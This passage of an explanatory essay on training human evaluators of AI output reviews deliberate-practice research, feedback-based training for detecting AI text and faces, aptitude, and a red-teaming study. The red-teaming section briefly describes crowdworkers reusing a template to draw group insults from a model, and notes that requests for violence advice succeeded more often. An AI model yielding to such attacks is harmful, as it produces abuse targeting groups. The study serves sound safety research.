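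0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61.

The corrected figure of 61% supports the original claim much better than 12% does, but it depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, and that a paper he co-wrote had put it at 0.8 or above. If both measures are assumed to have a reliability of 0.8, practice explains 46% of the variance.

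They also complained that the definition of deliberate practice kept changing. In some of Ericsson's papers a teacher had to design the practice, while in others the performers could design it themselves. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Seven of the eight results that the 2019 reanalysis counted as deliberate practice came from studies he had rejected.

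Ericsson and Harwell were right to remove watching television, because it isn't practice. But they chose their criteria for including studies after the results had been public for years, and a theory is hard to refute if its supporters can decide afterwards which studies count. The true figure for individualised practice in games, music and sport is probably well above 14%, but nobody can say with confidence that it is above 50%.

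Even people who practise seriously differ widely in how much practice they need to reach the same level. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study of chess players in which the practice needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours. Ericsson and Harwell suggest that some players may have spent long periods playing mostly socially, which would explain part of the range. Ability, the quality of practice and errors in remembering how much they practised could explain the rest.

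The dispute matters less to someone training evaluators than its intensity suggests. Hambrick and colleagues say it is uncontroversial that training can greatly improve a person's performance. They disagree with Ericsson about how much differences in practice explain differences *between* people.

### What variance explained does not say

Suppose everyone on a team practises for 40 hours and improves, but their scores still differ. The amount of practice can't explain those differences, because it was the same for everyone.

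A simple calculation shows how the figure can change while the benefit of practice stays the same. Suppose every ten hours of practice raises an evaluator's sensitivity (d′) by 0.2, and that everything else that affects d′ has a standard deviation of 0.4 and is unrelated to practice. The variance explained is then

(effect of one hour × SD of hours)² / [(effect of one hour × SD of hours)² + 0.4²].

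Suppose each hour of practice raises d′ by 0.02 in each of three teams, and other differences between people give d′ a standard deviation of 0.4. If everyone in a team practises for exactly 40 hours, each person's d′ rises by 0.8, but practice explains none of the variance in d′. If the hours vary with a standard deviation of 10, practice explains 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²), or 20%, of the variance. With a standard deviation of 20 hours, it explains 50%.

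Evaluators who have practised more can even perform worse than those who have practised less. Suppose Anna starts with a d′ of 0.5 and Ben with 1.5, and their manager gives Anna 40 hours of practice and Ben 10. Anna improves to 1.3 and Ben to 1.7. Anna practised more and improved more, but her score is still lower. Managers who send their weakest evaluators for extra training will often see this pattern and may wrongly conclude that the training doesn't work.

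The unexplained variance includes measurement error, the quality of the practice, the age at which people started, and anything else the researchers didn't record, so it isn't a measure of talent. Some of the explained variance may also reflect ability, if able people choose to practise more.

A manager mainly needs to know how much an hour of a particular exercise improves people, compared with similar people who didn't do it. Measuring this requires an experiment in which researchers decide who practises, and Macnamara et al. left such experiments out of their analysis.

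### A practice session for one evaluator

Hannah, the tester who worked on the pharmacy chatbot, passed a fluent answer that left out a serious interaction between two drugs. Her manager wants to know whether this was bad luck, so he asks a pharmacist to prepare a short test. Hannah wrongly flags one of ten sound answers. She catches eight of ten false statements but only three of ten omissions, so her training session will be about omissions.

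The pharmacist first watches Hannah read each answer and look up its claims. This is a good way to find false statements, but when an answer omits something, Hannah has no claim to look up. The pharmacist suggests that before reading the chatbot's answer, Hannah look up the drugs in the user's question and list what a safe answer must mention. Then she can compare the answer with her list.

For the session, the pharmacist prepares 24 answers at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the missing warning is prominent in the reference book and the answers are short. At the second, the answers are long and mention a less important interaction. At the third, whether a warning is needed depends on a detail in the question, such as the user's kidney disease. Half of the answers at each level are sound. The pharmacist also varies where the missing warning would have been. If it always belonged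 in the last sentence, Hannah might learn to check last sentences, which would be useless outside the exercise.

For each answer, Hannah writes down whether it is faulty, what is missing, and how confident she is, from 50% to 100%. She has to do this before seeing the correction. Otherwise she could easily persuade herself that she had known the answer all along, and she would learn nothing about her calibration.

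She immediately learns whether she was right, which warning was missing, why it matters and where she could have found it. After a mistake, she notes where her method failed. She may have failed to look up one of the drugs, missed the warning in the reference book, or listed the warning but wrongly thought the answer covered it. Each of these failures needs a different correction. Mistakes she made with high confidence deserve the most time, because in her normal work she would have had no reason to check them.

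Hannah moves up a level when she gets at least seven of eight answers right, which someone guessing would do only about 3.5% of the time. If she falls short, she gets eight new answers at the same level and leaves the harder ones for another day. The session should take no more than about an hour and a half, with a break. Ericsson and colleagues say that people can sustain deliberate practice for only a limited time each day and should do no more than they can fully recover from. Ericsson and Harwell note that musicians typically begin with 15 or 20 minutes a day. Because deliberate practice is tiring and brings no immediate reward, the manager should also count it as paid work and not expect Hannah to do it in the evening.

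A week later, Hannah takes a test without corrections. It has ten new omissions and ten sound answers, all written by a second pharmacist about drugs that did not appear in the session. It also includes a few false statements, to check whether focusing on omissions has made her miss other errors.

Suppose she now catches seven of the ten omissions and wrongly flags two of the ten sound answers. Her d′ for omissions has risen from about 0.76 to 1.37. If she had caught the same seven but flagged five sound answers, her d′ would have fallen to 0.52, and the session would mainly have made her more willing to flag answers.

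Even the better result is weak evidence that Hannah has improved. With so few cases, the 95% range around her gain of 0.6 is about −1.2 to 2.4. If a dozen evaluators took the same tests and gained 0.6 on average, the range would be about 0.1 to 1.1. To tell whether the session caused the gain, the manager would still need a similar group who took both tests without it.

Hannah's individual mistakes can still help the pharmacist plan the next session. If she does well with the drugs she practised on but poorly with new ones, she needs a wider variety of drugs before she needs harder cases. If she looks up the right warnings but still passes answers that lack them, she is failing to compare the warnings with the answer, and she could practise just that step using a list of warnings the pharmacist has already written.

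## What happened when people were trained

Several teams have compared trained and untrained people on one task, telling AI-generated text from human writing or AI-generated faces from real ones. This is a small part of an evaluator's work, and most participants were lay people. But the researchers knew the correct answer for every item, so they could tell participants within seconds whether each judgment was right.

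### Learning from corrections alone

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which of the two a person had written. They took passages from a large and varied collection of Czech writing and had GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. Each pair contained about 100 words from GPT-4o's continuation and about 100 words from what the human author had written next. Each participant judged 17 pairs, drawn at random from 672, plus three easy ones that only checked whether they were paying attention.

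The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group found out after every pair which text was which, while the other got its results only at the end. Nobody explained anything, so people had to work out for themselves what to look for.

Participants with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. The 95% ranges (62.4% to 67.8% and 52.0% to 58.7%) don't overlap. The 65.1% includes the first few pairs, when people had had little chance to learn, so it probably understates their accuracy by the end.

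A statistical model of the individual answers gives a rough idea of the improvement. In the feedback group, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.053 with each pair. There are 16 steps from the first pair to the seventeenth, so over the session the odds grew by a factor of

e^(16 × 0.053) ≈ 2.3.

The 95% range for this factor is about 1.5 to 3.5. With a factor of 2.3, someone who began at 55% would finish at about 74%. This estimate assumes steady improvement, but the group's scores rose and fell from pair to pair. Participants without feedback showed no significant change over the 17 pairs they judged.

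People learned, in part, to rely less on a bad rule. Participants found the AI's text easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when they found the human text easier to read. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4, so the rule still misled people, but less.

Several participants without feedback were wrong on most pairs. A person who sees no difference between the texts will be right about half the time, so someone who is consistently wrong can see a difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Milička and colleagues found nobody like this in the feedback group, presumably because people dropped a bad strategy once they saw it fail.

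The two groups were about equally confident, at 4.3 without feedback and 4.2 with it on a scale from 1 to 7. But without feedback, the more confident people were, the more often they were wrong, and the answers they were surest of were right less than half the time. Miller, Steward and colleagues found something similar with faces in *AI Hyperrealism*, where the people who made the most errors were the most confident. A manager with no answer key might well trust the most confident people.

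Feedback removed this pattern. It may also have made people better calibrated, as Milička and colleagues claim, but the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.086). The evidence is stronger that feedback stopped confidence from being misleading than that it made confidence a good guide to accuracy.

Explanations before the test may help less than examples. Milička and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Clark and others, who gave people one of three kinds of brief instruction. Some read about which signs to look for, some studied examples with explanations, and some compared a labelled pair of texts. All three groups improved, but only the improvement from examples was statistically significant.

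### Training people to see flaws in faces

Most courses on AI-generated faces have taught people to look for flaws. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a five-minute course of this kind in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, using faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. Their 664 participants were 283 super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and 381 controls of ordinary ability.

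Trainees saw six generated faces, each with a caption pointing out a fault, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces with feedback after each one and looked at the six faulty faces again. In the test, some people judged whether single faces were real, and others picked the generated face from a pair.

Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately, so the scores below compare different people, not the same people before and after training. The groups may also have differed in ways other than training. The controls in the table came from a website for paid research volunteers.

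| | Super-recognisers, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained | Controls, untrained | Controls, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single faces: generated faces spotted | 41% | 64% | 31% | 51% |
| Single faces: d′ | 0.02 | 0.74 | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| Single faces: criterion | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Pairs: correct choices | 54% | 64% | 42% | 48% |
| Pairs: d′ | 0.18 | 0.58 | −0.32 | −0.09 |

(The paper prints the trained controls' d′ for single faces as −0.07. Its other statistics fit +0.07: the reported gap between the two trained groups is 1.25 standard deviations, and a negative value would make it 1.49.)

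The share of generated faces that people spotted rose by 20 points or more in both groups, but this exaggerates the benefit because untrained people tended to answer "real", as their positive criterion shows, and trained people didn't. d′ and the criterion imply that overall accuracy on single faces rose from about 50% to 64% for super-recognisers and from about 41% to 51% for controls. The trained groups also did better on pairs, by 10 and 6 points. One face in each pair is always generated, so a general readiness to say "fake" can't explain that improvement.

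Before training, the controls' d′ was negative, which means they detected a real difference between human and generated faces but interpreted it the wrong way round, like the worst of the Czech participants. Miller and colleagues call this AI hyperrealism, where people judge generated White faces to be human more often than actual human faces. Five minutes of training corrected that mistake but left the controls at chance, and only the super-recognisers ended up above it.

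On single faces, d′ was 0.71 higher in trained super-recognisers and 0.56 higher in trained controls. Gray and colleagues found no significant difference between these gains, though the study could have missed an extra gain of up to about 0.4 in super-recognisers. The training didn't close the gap between the groups.

Trained people also took longer. A typical control took 1.6 seconds per single face without training and 3.0 seconds with it, while super-recognisers took 2.2 seconds without training and 4.3 with it. Looking longer may explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because a second group of untrained controls took 2.3 seconds and did no better than the faster group.

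Earlier results were mixed. Gray and colleagues review an experiment in which Nightingale and Farid showed people typical flaws and gave them feedback throughout the test. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, to 59%. Bray and colleagues showed one group labelled fakes, gave a second group advice once, and gave a third advice with reminders. All three scored around 60% and an untrained group scored 51%, but according to Gray and colleagues the differences were not statistically significant.

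Courses like these work only if the flaws they teach people to spot are present. Passport fraudsters sometimes blend two people's photographs so that both people can use the same passport. Robertson and colleagues left blurred hair and jawlines in such images, and training people to look for these flaws helped. Kramer and colleagues removed the obvious flaws and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but found no benefit.

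### When training makes people suspicious

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) used a stronger design in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*. They randomly assigned 184 people to training or a coffee break and tested everyone before and after, on 16 different faces each time. Half the faces were real. The course taught people to check a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and to look for flaws such as glasses that merge into the skin. The region-by-region method came from a course in matching photographs of strangers, a task that doesn't involve AI, where it had improved accuracy by 6%.

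Accuracy in the trained group rose from 67.4% to 71.1%, while the other group stayed at about 68%. The difference after training was 2.8 points and could have been chance (p = 0.08). But this small change in the total hides two large changes in opposite directions:

| After the training or break | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces recognised | 79.1% | 58.3% |
| Real faces recognised | 63.2% | 78.4% |

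The trained group mainly became more suspicious. Based on the group averages, its sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.94 to 1.15, while its criterion fell from 0.30 to −0.24. The untrained group's d′ stayed at 0.99.

This could do harm where fakes are rare. Suppose a moderator checks 1,000 profile photographs, of which 20 are generated. A moderator with the untrained group's rates would catch about 12 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 212 real people. One with the trained group's rates would catch about 16 fakes, four more, but would wrongly flag about 361 real people, roughly 150 more.

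The training helped mainly with faces made by a GAN (generative adversarial network), the family of generators that includes StyleGAN. Trainees recognised 25% of these fakes before training and 63% after it. The other fakes came from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. Trainees already recognised 89% of those before training, so they had little room to improve. However, each half of the test contained only four GAN faces, so a different four might have given a different result.

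### Teaching people to read their impressions differently

People who notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it may not need to learn to see anything new. In DISCERN-AI, a course of 15 to 20 minutes, trainees learn which of their first impressions to reverse. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), people take well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces to be human, but those qualities suggest AI. A memorable or quirky face is more likely to be real. Trainees also learn to ignore smiles and smooth skin, which don't help distinguish real faces from AI ones.

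*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments that tested the course with 661 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Training raised people's performance from below chance to above it, and the University of Southampton says it raised hits and lowered false alarms. If so, DISCERN-AI avoided the problem in Rehman and colleagues' course. The benefits remained in a surprise test 20 days later. However, the university is promoting its own work, and its announcement doesn't say how far above chance people scored.

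Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* and call training on specific flaws largely ineffective. Their course draws attention to six qualities, which the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* lists as distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says that looking for flaws has had limited success because generators now make fewer of them and fraudsters can choose pictures that have none.

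That kind of training seems to have some effect, since Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers scored well above chance after five minutes of it. But for ordinary people, correcting a mistaken impression may well be faster. An evaluation team could look for similar mistakes among its graders. If they consistently trust answers with many citations, for example, and those answers turn out to be worse, a short session might be enough to change how they judge citations, which they already notice.

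### Experts whom nobody trained

Some people are very good at this sort of task without taking any course. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read English articles of up to about a thousand words, half written by journalists and half by AI. The readers judged who or what had written each article, rated their confidence, and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They never learned whether they had been right.

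Five of the readers often used language models for writing and editing. Russell and colleagues found that the majority verdict of these five was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some came from a new model, o1-pro, and the researchers had paraphrased others or had the model disguise its style.

Four other readers rarely used language models or used them only for things other than writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than chance. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5, close to the experts' 4.4. They thought fancy words or a neutral tone were signs of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than a machine, although the reverse is true.

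Exposure to AI text alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the experts' success. One of the four poor readers used AI every day, for work in finance and operations. Milička and colleagues also found that people who used language models more often did no better, with or without feedback. The researchers used much shorter texts and asked about use in general rather than for writing, so their finding doesn't really conflict with the experts' success.

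Editing AI text may teach people more than using AI does, because it provides informal feedback. An editor who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that AI wrote it, reads it closely and has to fix what sounds wrong. The same editor also works on drafts by people. Over a year, the editor sees hundreds of labelled examples, and examples helped most in Clark's experiment.

Teachers read just as closely but seldom find out for certain which essays came from a machine. Milička and colleagues describe a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues in which both new and experienced teachers were overconfident about spotting AI essays. The experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but couldn't classify the weak ones, apparently because they didn't expect a machine to write badly.

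Selection certainly explains part of the result. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, only one of whom did well. They then found ten more people who also edited AI text, used language models often and had a professional background in writing or editing. These ten first judged five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five people passed by getting at least four right, and four of those five later got at least 54 out of 60.

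Only four of ten people with the right background qualified. The real share of capable people may be higher, because a test of only five articles is crude. Someone who judges 80% of such articles correctly would still fail 26% of the time. The people who passed weren't just guessing, because a guesser would almost never get 54 out of 60 right.

The first 60 of the 300 articles were also the test used to select the experts, so they were bound to do well on those. The other 240 are a fairer test, and the majority's only mistake was among them. So the experts' skill was real, but the study doesn't show that frequent users in general have it.

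The study of five experts also provides a good argument for feedback. One expert caught 28 of 30 paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, but only 5 of 30 by o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote to avoid detection. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Nobody told the expert that these verdicts were wrong, so the expert kept applying the rule. Someone in Milička and colleagues' feedback group would probably have dropped such a rule quickly.

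Russell and colleagues can't say how much of their skill the experts gained from their work and how much they already had. To find out, someone would have to recruit editors who had never used a language model, randomly assign half of them to work on AI drafts for several months, and then test everyone.

### From minutes of practice to months

The gains from training are easier to compare as changes in d′. When people choose between two items, d′ is √2 × z(share correct). The last row of the table shows the results for the intelligence analysts who learned to recognise AI-generated images in a single session.

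| Trainees and task | Training | Gain in d′ | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech speakers, pairs of texts | Corrections on 17 pairs | 0.4 | Random control group |
| Ordinary controls, single faces | 5 minutes | 0.6 | Separate untrained group |
| Ordinary controls, pairs of faces | 5 minutes | 0.2 | Separate untrained group |
| Super-recognisers, single faces | 5 minutes | 0.7 | Separate untrained group |
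| Super-recognisers, pairs of faces | 5 minutes | 0.4 | Separate untrained group |
| Volunteers, single faces | One short session | 0.2 | Random control group |
| Intelligence analysts, images | One session | 0.4 | Their own earlier scores |

For an unbiased judge, an increase in d′ from 1.0 to 1.4 raises accuracy from 69% to 76%, which is a good improvement for a few minutes of training. But finding rare faults reliably can take a d′ of about 3.

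Over all 300 articles, three of Russell and colleagues' five experts had a d′ above 3, and the other two were at about 2.3. The experts had longer texts, and the researchers had chosen them for their ability, so the whole difference between them and the trainees shouldn't be credited to practice. But some people can clearly reach a much higher level than trainees did in any of these short courses.

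The courses lasted only minutes, so they can't show how far training can take people. Simply extrapolating their results doesn't work either. If the Czech participants had kept improving at 0.053 log-odds per pair, their odds of being right would have been 200 times as high after a hundred pairs, and someone who started at 55% would have been right 99.6% of the time. Improvement must slow before then, but 17 pairs are too few to tell whether it slows at 75% or at 95%.

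Little is known about how long the gains last. The DISCERN-AI result is encouraging because the test came 20 days after a course that took only 20 minutes. Gray and colleagues did no follow-up and say that their training can't yet count as a lasting intervention. Milička and colleagues measured learning while people were still being corrected, so it's unknown whether they would have kept their new habits even for a day.

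It is also uncertain whether training on one AI model's output helps people detect another's. Gray and colleagues tested trainees on new faces, but these came from the same generator as the training faces. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel's team has shown that its training works for StyleGAN faces but does not yet know whether it works for faces from other generators. Even Russell and colleagues' experts detected some models' writing better than others'. One expert caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles with no false alarms, but caught only 80%, with a false alarm rate of 30%, on the batch with articles by Claude, which this expert had never used.

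These tests also differed from professional evaluation. Half of the items were fake, whereas serious faults are usually much rarer. Gray and colleagues allowed ten seconds per face, and Rehman and colleagues showed each face for at most 15 seconds, but a professional can often take an hour, look up a claim or ask a colleague. The short tests measured people's impressions, but most evaluators also need to investigate.

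None of the trainees had to find a bug in a model's code, rate the harm in an answer or get past a safeguard. The novice auditors who learned to judge property valuations had a task closer to these, and corrections with explanations helped them too. Prompt corrections would probably help AI evaluators, because their value doesn't depend on anything peculiar to faces or prose, but the gains may differ in size.

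An organisation with 60 graders could test this on its own work. It could randomly choose 30 to spend an hour a week for three months looking for planted errors, with an explained correction after each verdict. The other 30 would spend that hour on ordinary grading. Afterwards, everyone would judge 20 faulty and 20 sound answers from a model that wasn't used in the training, including kinds of error the trainees hadn't practised on. If graders differ in sensitivity (d′) by about 0.4, a trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting a gain of about that much. A second test three months later, with new answers, would show how much of the gain remained.

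## How far aptitude limits what training can do

If an organisation ran such a trial, the 30 trained graders would still differ from one another at the end. Their manager might put this down to aptitude, but that could mean three things. People may differ before training, learn at different speeds, or have different ceilings, meaning levels beyond which further training wouldn't help. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, someone who starts badly may learn fast, and a fast learner may stop improving early.

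If people differ only in where they start, everyone can learn to do the job, though some need a longer course. If they differ in how fast they learn, some cost more to train. Aptitude would rule a person out only if the highest level of skill they could reach was below what the job requires.

### What two people's scores can show

Suppose Maria judges 60% of cases correctly before training and Jonas 80%, and both take the same course. The gap between them could then narrow, persist or widen:

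| | Maria | Jonas | Gap in points | Gap in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.2 |
| The gap narrows | 75% | 85% | 10 | 0.7 |
| The gap persists | 70% | 90% | 20 | 1.5 |
| The gap widens | 65% | 95% | 30 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that neither of them favours either answer. The pattern depends partly on the scale. When both gain ten percentage points, the gap in percentages stays the same but the gap in sensitivity (d′) grows, because going from 80% to 90% takes a larger improvement than going from 60% to 70%. Percentages also cannot exceed 100, so an easy test can make a gap look narrower than it is. The organiser should choose the scale before seeing the results.

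Luck can narrow the gap too. Suppose people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.7 and the group averages 70% both times. Without training, people who scored 60% and 80% the first time will average 63% and 77% the second time, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. If the gap shrank to 10 after a course, the organiser could credit the course with only about four points of the ten-point reduction. This is another reason to test an untrained group.

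Tests before and after a course still can't separate speed from ceiling. Suppose that a person's score after t hours of practice is

ceiling − (ceiling − starting score) × e^(−rt),

where r is the speed of learning. Clara and David both start at 60%. Clara has a ceiling of 90% and learns slowly (r = 0.05), while David has a ceiling of 75% and learns three times as fast (r = 0.15). After five hours David is slightly ahead, and after ten hours both are at about 72%. After 40 hours Clara is at 86% and David is still at 75%. A manager who tested them after a ten-hour course would think they were equally promising.

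Separating them requires scores at many points, until the curves flatten. Even a flat curve doesn't prove that someone has reached a ceiling. The experienced typesetters in the research on deliberate practice probably seemed to have reached theirs, but they improved when their employer offered a bonus.

### People differ before training

The best evidence that people differ in skill before training comes from lay people judging faces. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) introduced the AI Face Test, which shows a real photograph and a face made by StyleGAN side by side for 1.5 seconds, then asks which is real. The first version has 75 pairs and the second has 60. Participants get no feedback after the three practice pairs, because the researchers wanted to measure existing skill. They gave each version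 to 250 American adults aged 18 to 45.

A week later, 100 people from the first group took the test again. Their two scores correlated at 0.70, or 0.88 after correcting for random error in the test, so high scores mostly reflected skill rather than luck. But the researchers had picked face pairs that separated strong performers from weak ones, and scores on an ordinary set of faces would probably be less consistent.

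Chow and colleagues then asked what predicts the skill. Their main candidate was object recognition, the ability to tell similar-looking objects apart. They measured it with unfamiliar computer-made figures. In one task, people memorised six figures and later picked them out from others. In another, they saw a figure for a second or less and then tried to find it among three. They also measured face recognition in the first group and general intelligence in the second.

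| Predictor | Correlation with the AI Face Test |
|---|---|
| Object recognition, first group | 0.22 |
| Object recognition, second group | 0.20 |
| Face recognition, first group | 0.20 |
| Intelligence, second group | 0.08 |
| Experience with AI, first group | −0.03 |

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If you pick two people at random, the one with better object recognition will do better on the AI Face Test about 56% of the time. Measurement error makes the relationship look weaker than it is, and when Chow and colleagues allowed for it, object recognition accounted for 14% to 23% of the differences between people. Face recognition explained no further differences once they took object recognition into account, apparently because face tests also draw on object recognition.

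Gauthier calls object recognition "a stable trait" in Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*. It may well be, but the retest covered one week and measured a different skill. The study also provides little evidence about the newest generators. Chow and colleagues deliberately chose an older one because almost everyone would have scored close to chance on newer faces, and the test could not have shown who was better at detecting them.

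James Dunn of UNSW Sydney and his colleagues compared how well 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people could spot AI-generated faces, after removing images with obvious flaws. According to *Too good to be true*, a preprint of the study, the super-recognisers did 7% better than the others, who were motivated and better than average, and 15% better than a more typical sample. People who were better at recognising human faces also tended to be better at spotting AI ones, across the whole range of ability.

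The 7% lead amounts to 0.55 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the comparison group will beat a randomly chosen super-recogniser about 35% of the time. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) also reports substantial overlap between the groups. Super-recognisers are better on average, but group membership poorly predicts an individual's ability.

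Some short courses have improved people's detection, which suggests that spotting AI faces is easier to train than ANU claimed in its announcement. ANU based its claim on the super-recognisers' limited success, but nobody in the study received any training, and a small advantage for people with a related talent doesn't show how much a course could help them or anyone else.

### Different tasks may favour different people

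Intelligence seems to matter for judging text, though it hardly mattered for faces. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) asked 194 American adults under 35 to judge 96 short texts. Half were news items from social media and blogs, and ChatGPT wrote the other half on the same topics. Participants also solved nine visual pattern puzzles, which measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

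Participants averaged a d′ of only 0.40, but the best tenth all scored above 1. Each additional puzzle a person solved went with a d′ about 0.09 higher, and the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between puzzles solved and d′. Empathy made no difference, and scores on an attention test had little connection with how well people judged the texts. People who spent more time on their phones and on social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human writing.

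It is unclear whether judging text depends more on intelligence and judging faces more on object recognition, because the two studies used different ability tests. Chein and colleagues measured intelligence with visual puzzles and didn't measure object recognition. Chow and colleagues measured intelligence with tests of grammar, vocabulary and paper folding, and found that the paper-folding test also reflected object recognition. A proper comparison would give the same people both tasks and the same ability tests.

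In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same 172 participants judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them AI-generated. How well people did on faces explained only 2% of the variation in how well they did on voices, and even that could have been chance (p = 0.053).

The title claims more than this result can support, because the voice scores were noisy. People averaged a d′ of 0.20 on voices, with a standard deviation of 0.45. On a test with 20 real and 20 cloned voices, luck alone would give the scores of equally skilled people a standard deviation of about 0.4. So luck probably caused most of the differences in voice scores, and luck on one test can't predict skill on another. A moderately strong link between the two skills could have produced the same result.

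People who were confident about faces did usually feel confident about voices as well, and confidence in one explained 66% of the differences in confidence in the other. If a manager moves a confident face-checker to voice recordings, that person will probably be confident there too, but the manager has no evidence yet that they will judge voices well.

### Do some people learn faster?

There is much less evidence about the speed of learning. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with better object recognition learned more quickly to tell cancerous blood cells from healthy ones. That task resembles an evaluator's job, since both involve looking for subtle signs of something wrong.

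In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) reports two studies, with 68 and 101 people. She paired poor-quality webcam photographs with ChatGPT-generated faces in a similar style. Most people could see a difference between the two kinds, but most also mistook the AI faces for the real ones. In the harder study, people with better object recognition learned more quickly which kind was which, even without feedback.

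When people practise without feedback, a gap between them may widen, but feedback could narrow it. For example, one person might have a d′ of 1 and another a d′ of −1, which means the second sees the difference just as well but has the labels the wrong way round. If neither leans towards either answer, the first is right 69% of the time and the second 31%. Telling both that the polished faces are the fakes could bring the second up to 69% within a minute, while the first would learn nothing new.

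Gauthier suggests that object recognition could help identify who would benefit most from training, though those people may be the ones with low scores. To find out, researchers would have to measure object recognition first, randomly assign people to a course with feedback or to no course, and see whose scores rise more. Gray and colleagues came closest to doing this. They found that five minutes of training helped super-recognisers and ordinary people by similar amounts, so the gap between them remained.

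### Red-teamers who do more and red-teamers who do better

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* provides early evidence on red-teaming from Anthropic's exercise with 324 crowdworkers. About 15% of the participants made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. These 50 or so people averaged roughly 620 attacks each, and the rest averaged fewer than 30. These figures measure only how much people did, so they don't show that a few red-teamers were exceptionally good.

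Producing more work can even lower its quality. On the platform that supplied most of the workers, people earned more if they finished more tasks, and some saved time by reusing a template. They asked the model for a word that insulted a certain group and began with a certain letter, then changed the group and the letter and asked again.

The researchers separately estimated how effective each worker was at drawing out harmful answers. They used an automatic scorer to rate the model's most harmful answer in each conversation, then fitted a statistical model to these ratings. Some workers were much more effective than others. Anthropic had assigned workers to models at random, so the most effective probably didn't just have the easiest targets, at least among those who made hundreds of attacks.

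The paper calls this "inherent efficacy", but the estimates can't show that it was inherent. Workers chose their own topics, and requests for advice on violence succeeded more often than attempts to get offensive language. Busy workers also made hundreds of attempts, so they could have improved with practice. It was also uncertain whether an attack had succeeded. When reviewers and the original worker rated the same attacks from 0 to 4, their agreement was 0.32, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

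The order of each worker's attacks would be more informative than the totals. If effective workers were already effective in their first ten conversations, they probably brought the skill with them, but if they became effective only after a hundred, they learned it on the job.

A cybersecurity contest provides newer evidence about a related skill, breaking into systems. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, during the 24-hour contest. Contestants had to find hidden text in each of 17 new challenges, for example by exploiting a flaw in a website. They could use an AI assistant.

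Eight of the ten highest scorers had been to two or fewer earlier contests, including four who had been to none. First-timers were about as common in the top ten (40%) as among all 41 participants (17 people, or 41%), so these results don't show that talent outweighed experience. The study offers little evidence about long experience, because only five participants had been to five or more contests.

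Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more. Seven of those eight high scorers rated their own expertise as at least intermediate, compared with 19 of the 41 participants overall. On one three-person team, the member who reported the most expertise earned 60% of the team's points, despite having been to only one earlier contest.

The contestants gave these ratings themselves, and people who are good at something may know it without being able to say why. Expertise in cryptography or web security comes from learning, which may have happened in lectures, at work or at home, and a count of earlier contests would miss that learning. So the study is better evidence that contest experience is a poor measure of what people know than that some people have a gift for hacking.

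### When practice makes ability matter less

In the late 1980s the psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed an influential theory of how the role of ability changes as people learn. Beginners have to understand the task and work out a method, which takes general reasoning ability. With practice the method becomes routine, and performance depends less on general ability and more on how quickly a person can perceive and respond.

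This happens only if the task is consistent, meaning that the same kind of case always requires the same kind of response, so people can mostly follow a routine. If cases keep changing in ways the routine can't handle, people have to keep reasoning, and general ability continues to matter. Ackerman's evidence came mainly from laboratory tasks and simulations, such as directing air traffic, so applying the theory to AI evaluators is an inference.

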